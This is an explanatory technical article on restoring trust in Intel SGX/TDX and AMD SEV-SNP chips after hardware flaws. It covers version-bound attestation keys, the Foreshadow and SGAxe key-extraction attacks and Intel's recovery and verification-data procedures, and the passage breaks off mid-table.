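# Restoring trust in a fleet of chips after a hardware vulnerability: TCB recovery and mass re-attestation

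## What attestation proves and what a hardware flaw takes away

TCB recovery is how a chip maker and the chip's users restore trust in the signed reports a chip produces about itself after a security flaw puts those reports in doubt. It applies to processors with a trusted execution environment (TEE), which protects code and data from the machine's own operating system and operator. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects part of a program inside a sealed container called an enclave. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine. Cloud customers use TEEs to run confidential work on computers that other people own. A regulator could use the same kind of report to check what AI chips are running, and would face the same problem when a flaw came to light.

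The protection holds only while the trusted computing base (TCB), the set of components it depends on, works as intended. In SGX, the TCB includes the processor, its microcode (low-level code that implements some of the processor's instructions) and several small programs that Intel supplies, according to *SoK*, a survey by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues of attacks on SGX and Intel's repairs. The operating system and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, are outside the TCB, and the design has to hold even if both are hostile.

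Intel can update SGX's supporting software and the CPU's firmware, both parts of the TCB, after a chip leaves the factory, but it can't change the CPU's logic. A mistake in the logic may still be repairable in practice, because new microcode can work around many hardware bugs, as Intel engineer Anati notes in the slides *TEE* (2016).

### One report, from chip to verifier

A distant user can't see any of this directly, so remote attestation exists to provide evidence of it. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference vocabulary for attestation, gives the example of a manufacturer that places an encrypted AI model on its customers' devices and releases the decryption key only to devices that pass a check. Suppose a company does the same with a rented server.

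The chip maker fixes a root secret in the chip at the factory, and nobody can replace this secret later. The chip derives its other keys from it. The most important of these here is the attestation key, which the chip or its trusted software uses to sign reports. Some chips derive the attestation key directly from the root secret, while others use the root secret to identify themselves to the maker's servers and set up an attestation key with the servers' help.

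When the company's software starts inside the TEE, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of its initial contents, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the software changes. The software then requests a report from the hardware. Under TDX, according to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, processor instructions assemble the fingerprint and other security attributes, and a small Intel enclave on the same host confirms that the result came from that host and signs it. The signed statement is the attestation report, which Intel calls a quote. It can also include data from the software. The company can ask for this data to contain a random number it has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new, and a public key with which to encrypt its reply.

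The verifier, in this case the company itself, checks the report. It follows a chain of certificates from the signature up to the chip maker's root certificate to confirm that a genuine chip signed the report. Next it compares the firmware versions with a table of versions the maker considers current. It also checks that the fingerprint belongs to the expected software and that the random number is the one it supplied. The first two checks require verification data (signed certificates, revocation lists and version tables), which Intel calls collateral. Intel's verification data expires 30 days after download, so a verifier has to keep fetching it.

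The outcome is rarely a plain yes or no. Intel notes that a machine with every update installed may still get a result other than "up to date", for instance because its owner has left on hyper-threading, which lets two tasks share one processor core. The company then has to decide whether that result is good enough. Birkholz and colleagues describe trustworthiness as a quality of the other machine and trust as a choice one makes about it.

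Attestation proves to the company only that software with a known fingerprint started on a genuine chip with certain firmware. The software may still be full of bugs. Even this limited proof depends on a promise by the chip maker. According to *Intel SGX Explained*, an independent analysis of the design by Costan and Devadas, the maker vouches in the attestation key's certificate that only the trusted hardware has the key and that the hardware uses it only for attestation. If someone else has the key, a valid signature no longer shows where the report came from.

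### Why a version number alone proves nothing

Each updatable component of the TCB has a security version number (SVN), which the maker raises when a security fix must be distinguishable from earlier versions. Intel defines a machine's TCB level as the combined patch versions of all its TCB components, so a server with current microcode but an old TDX module is still out of date.

Suppose a flaw in version 7 of a component lets an attacker take it over, and the maker has published version 8. The attacker keeps version 7 but writes 8 in the report's version field. If the same key signs reports for every version, the signature is valid and the verifier concludes that the machine is patched. AMD's older SEV and SEV-ES features relied on a version number that the chip's security processor reported about itself, according to enclaive's *TCB versioning*, documentation from a vendor of confidential-computing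 software. Under the rule in Birkholz and colleagues, a component does not normally vouch for itself. The preceding boot layer measures it, and an outside party, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the first layer.

The remedy is to give every version a different key, in such a way that old firmware cannot work out the keys of newer firmware. A chain of one-way functions shows how this can be done. Let *f* be a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, and let *k*ₙ be the key for version *n*, with

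*k*ₙ₋₁ = *f*(*k*ₙ).

The hardware derives the key for the highest possible version from the root secret, applies *f* repeatedly to reach version *n*, and gives the firmware only *k*ₙ. Version 8 can then compute *k*₇ by applying *f* once, but version 7 would have to reverse *f* to get *k*₈. Anati describes the same asymmetry in SGX, where a newer TCB can access an older one's storage keys so that users can keep their data across an update, but an older TCB cannot access a newer one's keys.

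AMD's certificate for an attestation key covers one physical processor running one set of firmware, as IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* explains. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, another vendor's documentation, lists the four version numbers that go into the key: the security processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. An attacker on version 7 can still write an 8 in the report, but can sign it only with the version 7 key, and AMD's certificate for that key lists version 7. SGX achieved a similar result differently. According to Anati, a machine had to register a new attestation key pair with Intel when its firmware or hardware got a new SVN.

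All of this assumes the flawed firmware never had access to the root secret. In a scheme like the chain above, an attacker with the root secret can compute the key for every version, including versions the maker hasn't written yet.

### Leaked data and leaked attestation keys

Hardware flaws differ greatly in what they let an attacker read. Many of the SGX attacks that van Schaik and colleagues catalogue reveal a program's memory access pattern, from which an attacker may infer a secret that the program handles. The developer can often prevent this by rewriting the code so that the pattern no longer depends on the secret. The loss can be serious, and no update will make the data secret again, but it is normally limited to what the attacked program held.

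An attestation key is also data, and some flaws expose it, as the Foreshadow attack on SGX showed in 2018. Whoever has the key can sign a report containing any fingerprint, the verifier's random number and their own public key, and the report will pass every check. The company in the example would send its decryption key to a computer with no protection, believing it was talking to its own software inside a TEE.

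van Schaik and colleagues built a working version of this. Their emulator runs SGX enclaves, including commercial ones, outside SGX and signs reports with leaked attestation keys. Once they had a key from one Intel processor, they could run the enclaves on almost any hardware, including AMD, ARM and Apple chips. The person running the emulator controls the machine completely and can read whatever the enclave receives.

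A forged report therefore does more harm than a leak of one program's data. Once forgers have the key, they no longer need the flawed machine, and they can try to obtain secrets that were never on it from any verifier that accepts the key. They still have the key after the machine is patched. An overseer who sends a machine no secrets and only wants to know what it is running loses nothing from an ordinary data leak on that machine, but a forged report defeats the overseer's whole purpose.

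The two cases can be hard to separate, though. van Schaik and colleagues registered one vulnerable server with the Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its contracts private. The network stored its master secret in their enclave even though they lacked the funds to take an active part in validating transactions. They extracted that secret, along with the server's attestation key. Because every node held the same secret, this data leak on one machine let them decrypt the internal state of every contract on the network.

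### The four steps and who performs them

Recovery must make the stolen key useless and let legitimate machines show that they are no longer vulnerable. The four steps are to fix the flaw, re-key the machines, change what verifiers accept, and re-attest. Four parties share the work. Through the third step, the table follows Intel's TDX instructions for a fix delivered through the BIOS.

| Step | Chip maker | Board or system maker | Machine operator | Verifier |
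|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | Writes and signs new firmware or microcode, and raises the SVN | Ships it in a BIOS update | Installs it and restarts the machine | |
| Re-key | Issues a certificate for the new version | | Registers the machine again and fetches the certificate | |
| Change what verifiers accept | Publishes verification data that marks the old version as out of date | | | Fetches the data and raises its minimum |
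| Re-attest | | | Has the machine produce a new report | Demands a new report from every machine it accepted before, and withdraws access from those that fail |

The second step is also called re-provisioning. Intel aims to run a recovery twice a year as part of its regular platform updates, so recovery is routine maintenance as well as an emergency procedure.

The operator takes part in three of the four steps, yet is one of the parties a TEE is supposed to guard against. A verifier cannot install anything on the server, and it cannot trust the operator's claim that an update has been installed. Van Schaik and colleagues observe that SGX cannot rely on ordinary update channels for this reason, since its designers assume a malicious operating system. Intel instead passes SGX microcode to board makers, who have to vet a BIOS update for each product separately because a bad one can damage the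 board. The verifier can only refuse to trust the server. Refusal is effective when keys depend on the version, because an operator who skips the update cannot obtain a key that the maker has certified for the new version.

In the earlier example, the rented server runs version 7, and an attacker has used the flaw to copy its attestation key. The maker has version 8 ready.

A new key does not help if the operator has not installed the fix, because the attacker would copy the new key in the same way as the first.

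If the operator installs version 8 but the server keeps signing with its old key, the company receives reports from both the repaired server and the forger, and all of them trace back to the same certificate. The company cannot tell which reports are forged, so it must accept them all or reject them all.

Suppose next that the server has version 8 and a new key, but the company still accepts version 7. The server is fixed, but the forger is unaffected because a report signed with the stolen key still meets the company's minimum. Something close to this happened with PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray discs on PCs, which went on accepting machines that Intel's attestation service had marked as out of date. Van Schaik and colleagues used attestation keys from such machines and extracted disc decryption keys from the player's enclaves. A verifier can also end up accepting an old version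 without choosing to. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, Intel's current schedule, shows that the company's service offers new verification data on request on the day of disclosure, but serves it by default only 12 months later. For the recovery that Intel announced on 10 February 2026, the default changes on 10 February 2027. The delay gives operators a grace period, during which verifiers still accept machines that lack the fix, but it also gives the forger more time to use the stolen key.

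Finally, the company may raise its minimum to version 8 but apply it only to new connections. A forger it admitted last month, on a report that was acceptable then, keeps its open session and its access. To remove the forger, the company has to ask every machine it accepted earlier for a new report and disconnect those that cannot produce one. Even then, the forger has the decryption key the company sent and can keep reading any copy of the model that the key opens.

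## Working out what a flaw has exposed

When a chip maker learns of a flaw, its engineers first have to work out which secrets an attacker could have read, because that determines the remedy. Giving the rented server a new attestation key is pointless if the attacker only copied a customer's files, or if they have the root secret and can derive the new key too.

The table assumes that the maker can fix the flaw itself, since new keys are no use without a fix.

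| What the attacker has | What they can do with it | What suffices once the flaw is fixed | What does not suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program's data | Read it, and use any passwords or keys in it | Replace those passwords and keys, and rewrite the program if its own code caused the leak | A new attestation key. Data that nobody can change, such as medical records, stays exposed |
| A machine's attestation key | Forge reports | Issue a new attestation key and have verifiers refuse the old one | The fix alone, or a new key while verifiers still accept the old one |
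| The key that certifies a machine's attestation keys | Certify attestation keys of their own making | Issue a new certifying key for the new firmware version and a new attestation key under it, and have verifiers refuse the old certifying key | A new attestation key alone, or refusing forged attestation keys one by one |
| A chip's root secret | Derive that chip's keys for every firmware version, including future ones | Refuse the chip permanently and replace it | Any firmware update, version number or certificate |
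| A key shared by a whole product line | Defeat whatever the key protects on every chip in the line | Put a new key in every chip and refuse the old one. If the key is part of the hardware, replace the chips or stop relying on it | Patching or refusing only the chip that leaked it |

In Intel's newer attestation scheme, each machine creates its own attestation key and signs it with a certifying key, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), for which Intel issues a certificate. An attacker who has the PCK can create and certify a new attestation key without having to steal an existing one.

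SGX chips also have two root secrets, as van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin explain in *SGAxe*. The Root Seal Key protects data that enclaves store on disk, and Intel keeps no copy of it. The Root Provisioning Key identifies the chip when it asks Intel for an attestation key, so Intel keeps a copy. An attacker with the Root Seal Key could decrypt stored data, including any attestation key. With the Root Provisioning Key, they could pose as the chip and ask Intel for new keys. The researcher Ermolov claims to have extracted both from end-of-life Intel processors, though Mithril Security, in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, sees no practical damage from it.

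Someone who steals only a derived key, as in Foreshadow, cannot work back to the root secret, so recovery may be possible even after a very damaging leak.

### Foreshadow

Foreshadow exploited speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions ahead of time and discards the results if it should not have run them. The discarded work can leave traces that reveal data. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the attack could read everything in an enclave's memory and the contents of the processor's registers. The data had to be in the L1 cache, a small, fast memory next to the processor core, but an attacker who controlled the operating system could bring it there without the enclave running any instructions. The basic version of the attack did not require administrator rights.

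Foreshadow didn't require a mistake in the enclave's code either. Intel had argued that enclave developers were responsible for preventing side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from the side effects of a computation, but developers could do nothing to stop Foreshadow.

The same was true of Intel's own enclaves. SGX relies on one of them, the quoting enclave, to sign attestation reports. Another, the provisioning enclave, obtains the attestation key, encrypts it with a sealing key and gives the encrypted copy to the operating system to store on disk. To sign a report, the quoting enclave has the processor derive the sealing key again and uses it to decrypt the attestation key. Intel's developers knew the architecture in detail, and their enclaves erased sensitive data as soon as possible. According to Van Bulck and colleagues, nobody had found an obvious security flaw in them. Foreshadow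 still exposed the quoting enclave's sealing key, which the researchers used to decrypt the machine's attestation key.

The researchers then used the key to sign counterfeit reports and submitted them to the Intel Attestation Service, the server that checked SGX reports for verifiers at the time. The server accepted them as proof that a genuine enclave was running, although the code was running outside SGX under the researchers' complete control. The researchers also extracted a key from Intel's launch enclave, which controls whether other enclaves may start, and used it to start rogue enclaves (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018, *Foreshadow*). These demonstrations are much stronger evidence than a finding that some enclave memory is readable, because they show that the researchers had the complete, correct keys and that Intel's checks could not distinguish counterfeit reports from genuine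 ones.

The paper puts the number of devices affected by the extracted keys in the millions, which may seem odd, since the researchers did not attack millions of machines. The reason is Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), the group signature scheme that SGX used for attestation. In an ordinary signature scheme, each machine has its own public key, so a verifier can recognise the machine. In EPID, a group of machines shares one public key *P*, while each machine *i* has its own private key *s*ᵢ. For any message *m*,

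Verify(*P*, *m*, Sign(*s*ᵢ, *m*)) = valid for every machine *i* in the group.

In the scheme's unlinkable mode, a verifier learns that some member of the group signed the message, but not which one, and cannot tell whether two signatures came from the same machine. Intel designed it this way to protect owners' privacy. Intel grouped machines by processor type and TCB version, and a group could contain millions of machines.

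The attacker's forged report therefore looked like a report from any of those machines. A verifier who knew that one machine had leaked its key could not, on its own, pick out that machine's signatures. *Enhanced Privacy ID*, an article on the scheme, explains that a verifier cannot tell the attacker from a real device until someone revokes the stolen key. The other machines' keys were still private, but their reports had lost much of their value as evidence.

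The claim that a single leaked key endangered all of SGX holds most clearly for verifiers that used EPID's unlinkable mode. Van Schaik and colleagues point out in *SGAxe* that this mode is not the recommended default. In linkable mode, a verifier can recognise repeated signatures from the same key, so it would notice if a thousand supposedly separate machines all signed with that key. It still could not tell that the first report from an unfamiliar machine was a forgery.

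Recovery was possible because the researchers had extracted derived keys, not the root secret. In their conference slides, Van Bulck and colleagues list the remedy as new Intel microcode for TCB recovery, along with disabling hyper-threading. A machine's TCB version determined its EPID group, so patched machines could join a new group while verifiers treated the old one as out of date.

Even with new attestation keys, an operator recovering from Foreshadow still had to decide whether to trust data that the machine had stored before the update. An attacker with an enclave's sealing key could have decrypted the enclave's stored data, changed it and encrypted it again, and SGX gave the enclave no way to detect the change.

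The flaw was also broader than the first reports suggested. Researchers reported the SGX attack in January 2018, and Intel's investigation then uncovered two related variants. *Foreshadow-NG* (Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) explains that one might let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory, and the other might let one virtual machine read data belonging to others on the same server. A cloud provider that had never used SGX was therefore affected too, and an assessment that considered only the SGX attack would have missed its machines.

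### SGAxe and the limits of a successful recovery

Intel later built protection against Foreshadow into its hardware, including the Coffee Lake Refresh processors of 2018. In 2020, van Schaik and colleagues still extracted an attestation key from one of these processors, a Core i9-9900K. Their attack, SGAxe, built on CacheOut, an earlier attack that could read an enclave's memory even while the enclave was idle.

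The researchers tested a machine that Intel considered safe. It had the latest microcode, the latest SGX development kit and the latest version of Intel's quoting enclave, which included new defences against another attack. They installed a separate graphics card because Intel considered the built-in one insecure. They also switched on a processor feature that operating systems normally disable on these machines. However, SGX is meant to withstand an attacker who controls the operating system, and Intel considered SGX safe with the feature on. Before the attack, Intel's attestation server rated the machine as trusted.

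An ordinary laptop computed the sealing key within seconds from data collected over five runs of the quoting enclave. The researchers used that key to decrypt the machine's private EPID keys for both linkable and unlinkable attestation. They could then pass off software running outside SGX as a genuine enclave, as with Foreshadow.

The trusted rating had meant only that the machine met all of Intel's requirements at the time. According to the paper, the researchers notified Intel in October 2019 and published initial results on 27 January 2020, while Intel scheduled the microcode fix for the SGX leak for 9 June. For more than four months, the leak was public and a verifier could not protect itself by accepting only up-to-date machines. The Hacker News (2020) gives a somewhat different account, saying Intel had already issued microcode fixes for CacheOut to computer makers in January. It also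 reports that Intel would carry out a TCB recovery to invalidate all the attestation keys it had signed until then.

CacheOut got around a fix that Intel had released in November 2019 for a closely related flaw, so installing that update did not prevent the attack. Each recovery blocked the known way to get the attestation key, but SGX still kept that key on disk in much the same way as in 2018. Any Intel-signed enclave on the machine could derive the sealing key. This made it easy to pass the attestation key between Intel enclaves, but it also meant that a new way to read enclave memory could expose the attestation key again.

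The Foreshadow researchers stressed that they had exploited a bug in the implementation, and that the architecture of SGX remained valuable. Anjuna, a company that sells software for SGX, called this a silver lining. The distinction is fair, because a maker can fix an implementation bug without giving up the design. But in their slides the researchers also advised designers of TEEs to avoid single points of failure, and SGAxe supports that advice. If one key is enough to impersonate a machine, replacing it helps only until someone finds another bug that exposes the new one.

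### How often SGX needed repair

The SGX.Fail survey by van Schaik and colleagues shows how common such flaws were. It sorts attacks by what they leak, who has to fix them and which processors they affect. Nine of its entries from 2018 to 2022 required microcode from Intel, and some of these entries cover several related attacks. The last column of the table counts the affected processor generations, out of the eight the survey compares.

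| Flaw | Year | What an attacker could learn | Generations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | 2018 | Enclave memory and processor registers | 3 |
| SA-00219 | 2019 | The first 8 bytes of every cache line (a small block of memory), and registers | 5 |
| MDS | 2019 | Data on its way to or from memory, and some registers | 5 |
| Plundervolt and V0LTpwn | 2019 | Keys used by the processor's encryption instructions | 7 |
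| CacheOut | 2020 | Enclave memory and registers | 5 |
| CrossTalk | 2020 | Derived keys, random numbers and some control registers | 6 |
| PLATYPUS | 2020 | Encryption keys and the path a program takes through its code | 7 |
| MMIO Stale Data | 2022 | Derived keys, random numbers and some control registers | 8 |
| ÆPIC Leak | 2022 | Part of enclave memory, and registers | 2 |

That is nearly two flaws a year, but not necessarily two recoveries, because Intel planned one recovery for both 2022 flaws. Skylake, Kaby Lake and Coffee Lake (2015 to 2017) each had eight of the nine flaws. Coffee Lake Refresh was not vulnerable to Foreshadow but had seven others. Comet Lake (2020) and Ice Lake (2021) each had four, and Rocket Lake (2021) had two.

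Recent chips have lower numbers partly because their hardware is better and partly because researchers had less time to study them. ÆPIC Leak affected only Ice Lake and Rocket Lake, the two newest generations in the comparison. An operator who had replaced older machines with these to escape the earlier flaws would have been newly exposed to this one.

The software's developer could not fix any of the nine, and could at most keep the software from running on affected machines or on machines with a risky setting such as hyper-threading. According to the survey, developers are responsible for preventing other attacks, such as those that rely on memory access patterns or on programming errors inside the enclave. But Intel is also a developer, and its quoting enclave can contain programming errors too. An error in an ordinary enclave endangers that program's data, while the same error in the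 quoting enclave could expose the attestation key and require a TCB recovery.

The survey's categories can also make a flaw look less serious than it is. MDS alone gives an attacker little choice over which data they see, but an attacker who can also pause an enclave at a chosen moment can target particular secrets. Van Schaik and colleagues note that neither developers nor Intel's microcode updates stop attackers from using pauses this way. An engineer assessing a new leak therefore has to consider it together with known weaknesses that haven't been fixed.

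### Who could have used the flaw

Once the maker knows which secret was at risk, it has to work out who could have reached it. If software alone can carry out the attack, anyone who could run code on the machine is a suspect. With Foreshadow, that included other customers renting space on the same server. ÆPIC Leak required more control. According to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the SGX.Fail survey's companion website, a cloud provider's administrators could plausibly have used it, but customers could not.

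If an attack requires physical access, only people who have handled the hardware could have carried it out. This may reassure a company that trusts its cloud provider's staff, but it gives little assurance to a regulator checking an operator's AI chips, because the operator has physical access from the start. Locking the machine away now may not help either, because an attacker could have taken the key from a second-hand processor months or years before its present owner installed it. Elod raises this problem in connection with TEE.fail, a physical attack from 2025, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's user forum.

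The damage also depends on whether an attacker has to repeat the work for every chip. Under a scheme that identifies individual machines, a stolen attestation key lets the attacker impersonate only one machine, so forging reports from a thousand machines takes a thousand thefts. EPID's unlinkable mode removed this limit, because a verifier could not tell that all the forgeries came from one key. Applications can also remove it, as the Secret Network did by giving every node the same master secret. The maker therefore has to find out how many chips an attacker must reach and how many chips' reports become doubtful as a result. With Foreshadow, an attacker had to reach only one chip to make the reports of millions doubtful.

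### Whether anyone would know

Evidence that someone has exploited a flaw is hard to find. On the Foreshadow website, Van Bulck and colleagues say a victim is "not likely" to be able to detect the attack. It leaves no traces in typical log files, and an attacker with full control of the machine could probably alter the logs anyway. Forged reports don't reveal the attack either, because each has a valid signature. Linkable signatures may expose a stolen key that is used in too many places, but not one that is used sparingly.

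Even good records can leave it uncertain whether anyone has exploited a flaw, as happened with the Secret Network. Every ordinary registration left a permanent entry on the blockchain, and the developers estimated from these entries that 4% of the nodes registered before 4 October 2022 were potentially vulnerable. But SGX.Fail explains that an attacker could have prepared a vulnerable machine with the help of an existing node, without leaving an entry, so the estimate leaves out anyone who was deliberately hiding. The paper concludes that nobody can know for certain whether someone had tried the attack before.

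An attacker can also steal a secret long after the fix. On the Secret Network, an attacker had to get the encrypted master secret onto a vulnerable machine before the developers blocked new registrations on 4 October, but could then extract it even years later without contacting the network again. A search for suspicious activity after the fix would therefore find nothing. Some node operators may have accidentally gained the ability to extract the secret when they registered an affected machine.

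A lack of evidence that keys were stolen is therefore a poor reason to leave them in place. It is safer to assume that every key the vulnerable version could have exposed was stolen on the day the machine first held it. The date on which researchers reported a flaw also does not show when attackers first knew about it. Two teams found Foreshadow independently and reported it to Intel only 20 days apart, on 3 and 23 January 2018, and others could have found it earlier without reporting it.

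## Recovering an Intel fleet: new microcode, new keys, new verification data

An operator who assumes that someone else has every exposed key must replace those keys on every machine and give verifiers a way to tell the new keys from the old. Intel has a set procedure for the four steps of recovery on SGX and TDX machines.

Intel calls each round of this routine an event and numbers it. The latest on its current schedule is event 21, from February 2026. One event usually covers several flaws. Event 20, from August 2025, covered six security advisories (Intel's public notices about flaws), and event 21 covered two. The work also varies by processor. For event 20, servers with older Ice Lake processors needed nothing, but those with Granite Rapids processors, part of Intel's Xeon 6 line, needed new microcode in the BIOS and a new TDX module, the Intel software that manages protected virtual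 machines.

### Getting the fix onto the machine

A fix can be available before verifiers can require it. On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw that its employees had found in Xeon 6 processors with TDX, and released microcode to fix it. The advisory described the TCB recovery only as "planned" and gave no date. Operators could protect their machines immediately, but verifiers did not yet have the new version table they needed to require the fix.

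Microcode can reach the processor through a BIOS update from the board maker, or the operating system can load it from a file. Loading it from the operating system is faster because the operator doesn't have to wait for the board maker, but attestation doesn't always reflect microcode loaded this way.

One reason is that some fixes take full effect only when the processor loads them from the BIOS, as Intel (2021) notes in a white paper on microcode updates. The other is that the processor records its microcode version when software first uses SGX after a restart, and its reports normally show that version until the next restart. Suppose a server has been running enclaves since the morning and its operating system loads a fix at noon. The fix works from then on, but an attacker may have read an enclave's secrets while the old microcode was still running, so a report that showed the new version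 for that enclave would be misleading.

Intel's schedule therefore labels each fix with what the operator has to do before attestation shows it.

| What the fix changes | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| Microcode that counts only when the BIOS loads it | Install a BIOS update and restart |
| A signed Intel module inside the BIOS | Install a BIOS update and do a cold reset, which means switching the power off and on |
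| Microcode that the operating system can load, for SGX | Load it, shut down every enclave and run the EUPDATESVN instruction. If the operating system doesn't support this, restart and load the microcode before the first enclave starts |
| Microcode that the operating system can load, for TDX | Load it without a restart if the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) supports this. Otherwise restart |
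| The TDX module | Replace it without a restart if the hypervisor supports this. Otherwise restart |
| One of Intel's own SGX enclaves | Update and reload the enclave, with no restart |

If an operator can't use the operating system route for microcode, a BIOS update is the fallback.

### Updating the attested version without a restart

Restarting a server interrupts everything running on it, including work unrelated to SGX. Intel therefore added EUPDATESVN, a processor instruction that updates the recorded microcode version to the current one without a restart. It works only when the memory reserved for enclaves is empty.

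On the server in the noon example, the operator would load the new microcode, block any new use of SGX, shut down every enclave and clear the enclaves' memory. The operator's system software would then run the EUPDATESVN instruction. The processor checks that the memory is empty, replaces an internal encryption key and records the new version. Enclaves can then start again, and their reports will show the new microcode. If any enclave memory is still in use, the instruction fails and the recorded version doesn't change. If the recorded version was already current, the instruction succeeds with a code meaning "no update", and Intel recommends checking that the right microcode was loaded.

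The shutdown prevents a compromised enclave from surviving the update and attesting under the new version number. Reshetova (2025), in *x86/sgx*, the Linux code for EUPDATESVN, assumes that whenever a microcode update is related to SGX, an attacker may already have compromised every running enclave and SGX's internal keys. EUPDATESVN lets the operator avoid restarting the whole machine, but enclave users still face an interruption.

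Linux took several years to support it. Zhang (2022) proposed a first version in March 2022, in *Support microcode updates affecting SGX*. The code Linux adopted arrived in version 6.19. Hansen (2025) submitted it on 1 December 2025, noting that until then anyone who updated microcode had to reboot before enclaves could attest to the new version.

Linux tries EUPDATESVN whenever a program starts using SGX and no other program has it open, as Reshetova explains. The operator doesn't have to run anything by hand, but every program and virtual machine that uses SGX has to close first. A server that always has at least one enclave running will report the old version indefinitely, even though it has the fix. The developers had considered shutting down enclaves automatically after each microcode update, but Reshetova rejected this as too intrusive because few updates change the security version.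 Some older processors don't have EUPDATESVN, so their operators still have to restart.

For TDX, Intel offers a "TD-preserving" update, which replaces the TDX module while protected virtual machines keep running. Operators whose hypervisor doesn't support it have to restart the machine. The TD-preserving update is more convenient than EUPDATESVN, but a virtual machine that keeps running through it has already run under the flawed module, and the new module can't undo anything an attacker did to that virtual machine during that time. A cautious verifier might therefore require the virtual machine to start afresh.

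### New keys and new certificates

A running machine's processor will not load microcode with a lower security version than it already has, according to *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post by the moderator Scott_R_Intel on Intel's user forum. If an attacker gets the old microcode running some other way, that microcode can derive only the old keys. Anati explains that an update to an enclave's own software changes only the key that protects its stored data. A firmware update also changes the provisioning key, with which the chip identifies itself to Intel, so in the present scheme the machine gets a new PCK, the key that certifies its attestation keys.

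Intel then has to issue a certificate for the new PCK. On Xeon Scalable servers, the processors in a machine agree on shared platform keys. The BIOS puts these keys in a file called the platform manifest, encrypted so that only Intel's registration server can read them. Intel computes the public half of the PCK from the manifest and certifies it.

After a recovery that changes firmware other than the TDX module, the operator has to register the server again with an updated manifest. Intel provides a program that does this automatically when the server starts. If the server has no internet connection, the operator can copy the manifest to another computer and send it from there. If the operator forgets to re-register the server, there may be no certificate for the new version, as Intel warns in its certificate service documentation, and without one the server can't prove that it has the fix.

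Each certificate covers one machine at one TCB level. It lists version numbers for 16 components, plus one for the small Intel enclave that uses the PCK. For a partly updated machine, the service returns the certificate for the highest level the machine has reached.

The service can also supply certificates for all the levels it supports, including older ones, so a recovery does not by itself cancel the certificate that a thief may be using. That certificate still shows the old version numbers, and the thief is shut out only when verifiers use a table that marks those numbers as out of date. (Intel can also revoke the certificates of individual machines.)

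A TDX module update is an exception, because it changes neither the PCK nor its certificate. The processor, not the module, records the module's version in the report, and the verifier compares that version with Intel's table. This kind of update is quicker for operators, but it relies on the processor and its microcode being sound.

### From Intel's server to anyone's

SGX originally used EPID, a group signature scheme. A repaired machine joined a new group through Intel's provisioning server, and the Intel Attestation Service checked the machine's reports.

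Intel restricted access to the test version of its EPID attestation service on 29 September 2024 and closed the service on 2 April 2025, according to its *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*. By the time it closed, Intel no longer supported many of the processors that used EPID, and newer processors could not use it. Intel says Ice Lake and later Xeon Scalable processors support only the certificate scheme because data centre customers wanted more control and less reliance on Intel's infrastructure.

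| | EPID, until April 2025 | Certificates, now |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | A private key belonging to a group | The machine's own attestation key, which its PCK certifies |
| Re-keying after a fix | The machine joins a new group through Intel's server | The operator registers the machine again if necessary and fetches a certificate for the new version |
| Who checks reports | Intel's attestation service | Anyone with Intel's verification data |
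| When old versions stop passing | When Intel changes the setting on its server | When each verifier starts using the new table |
| What a verifier learns about the machine | In unlinkable mode, only its group | Which machine it is |

With the old service, Intel controlled when updates were enforced across the whole fleet. In 2022, it planned to start enforcing a set of microcode and software updates on its test service on 21 June and on its live service on 19 July. After faults turned up in some of the affected products, Intel postponed enforcement, aiming to start it by 18 April 2023. Every verifier that relied on the service had to wait unless it had its own way to recognise machines without the fix.

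A verifier can now enforce a fix as soon as Intel publishes the verification data. But the whole fleet no longer shares a single enforcement date, and a verifier that doesn't request a specific table gets the default one from Intel's service.

### Choosing a version table

For most of the year after a recovery, Intel's certificate service offers at least two valid tables. A verifier that requests "early" data gets the table for the newest event. A verifier that requests "standard" data, or doesn't specify, gets the newest table that is at least 12 months old. In March 2026, the early table was for event 21 and the standard table was still for event 18.

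Intel signs both the older and the newer table, so a valid signature doesn't show which one a verifier has. A verifier may get its table from the operator of the machine it is checking. An operator who hasn't installed a fix could supply the older table, and the machine would pass. In *Act now*, Beekman (2025) writes that his company Fortanix, which sells confidential-computing software, raised the problem with Intel in September 2024.

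Intel responded in April 2025 with a signed list of TCB evaluation data numbers. Each recovery event has a number, which appears in that event's table. A verifier can fetch the list, find that 21 is the newest number, and reject any table numbered below the minimum its policy allows. It can also request a table by number. In March 2026, for example, a verifier that required the fixes from event 20 but not yet those from event 21 could request table 20. Requesting "early" or "standard" would not have returned that table.

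A verifier also needs a current copy of the table it chooses. Intel's terms don't allow production systems to fetch data from its service each time they check a report, so operators and verifiers have to keep local copies. After a recovery, the operator has to refresh the machine's certificate and the verifier has to refresh its version table. A verifier with an old table will still accept unrepaired machines, while one with the new table will reject repaired machines that still present their old certificates.

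### One event on two servers

Suppose two operators each have a Granite Rapids server that runs protected virtual machines under TDX. Event 20 included a flaw that could let a privileged user on the machine, such as its operator, write to memory outside the permitted area and gain further privileges. Intel rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10, or "High".

Operator A installs the new BIOS and version 2.0.08 of the TDX module on 1 September 2025, registers the server again and fetches its new certificate. On 1 March 2026, A installs module version 2.0.14 for event 21. Operator B installs nothing. The table assumes that neither server has a risky setting switched on and that verifiers refresh their data on the day it changes. Intel's dates are real, and the operators' are examples.

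| Date | What happens | Server A, early data | Server A, default data | Server B, early data | Server B, default data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2025 | Intel publishes the table for event 20 | Out of date | Up to date | Out of date | Up to date |
| 1 September 2025 | A installs the fixes and gets a new certificate | Up to date | Up to date | Out of date | Up to date |
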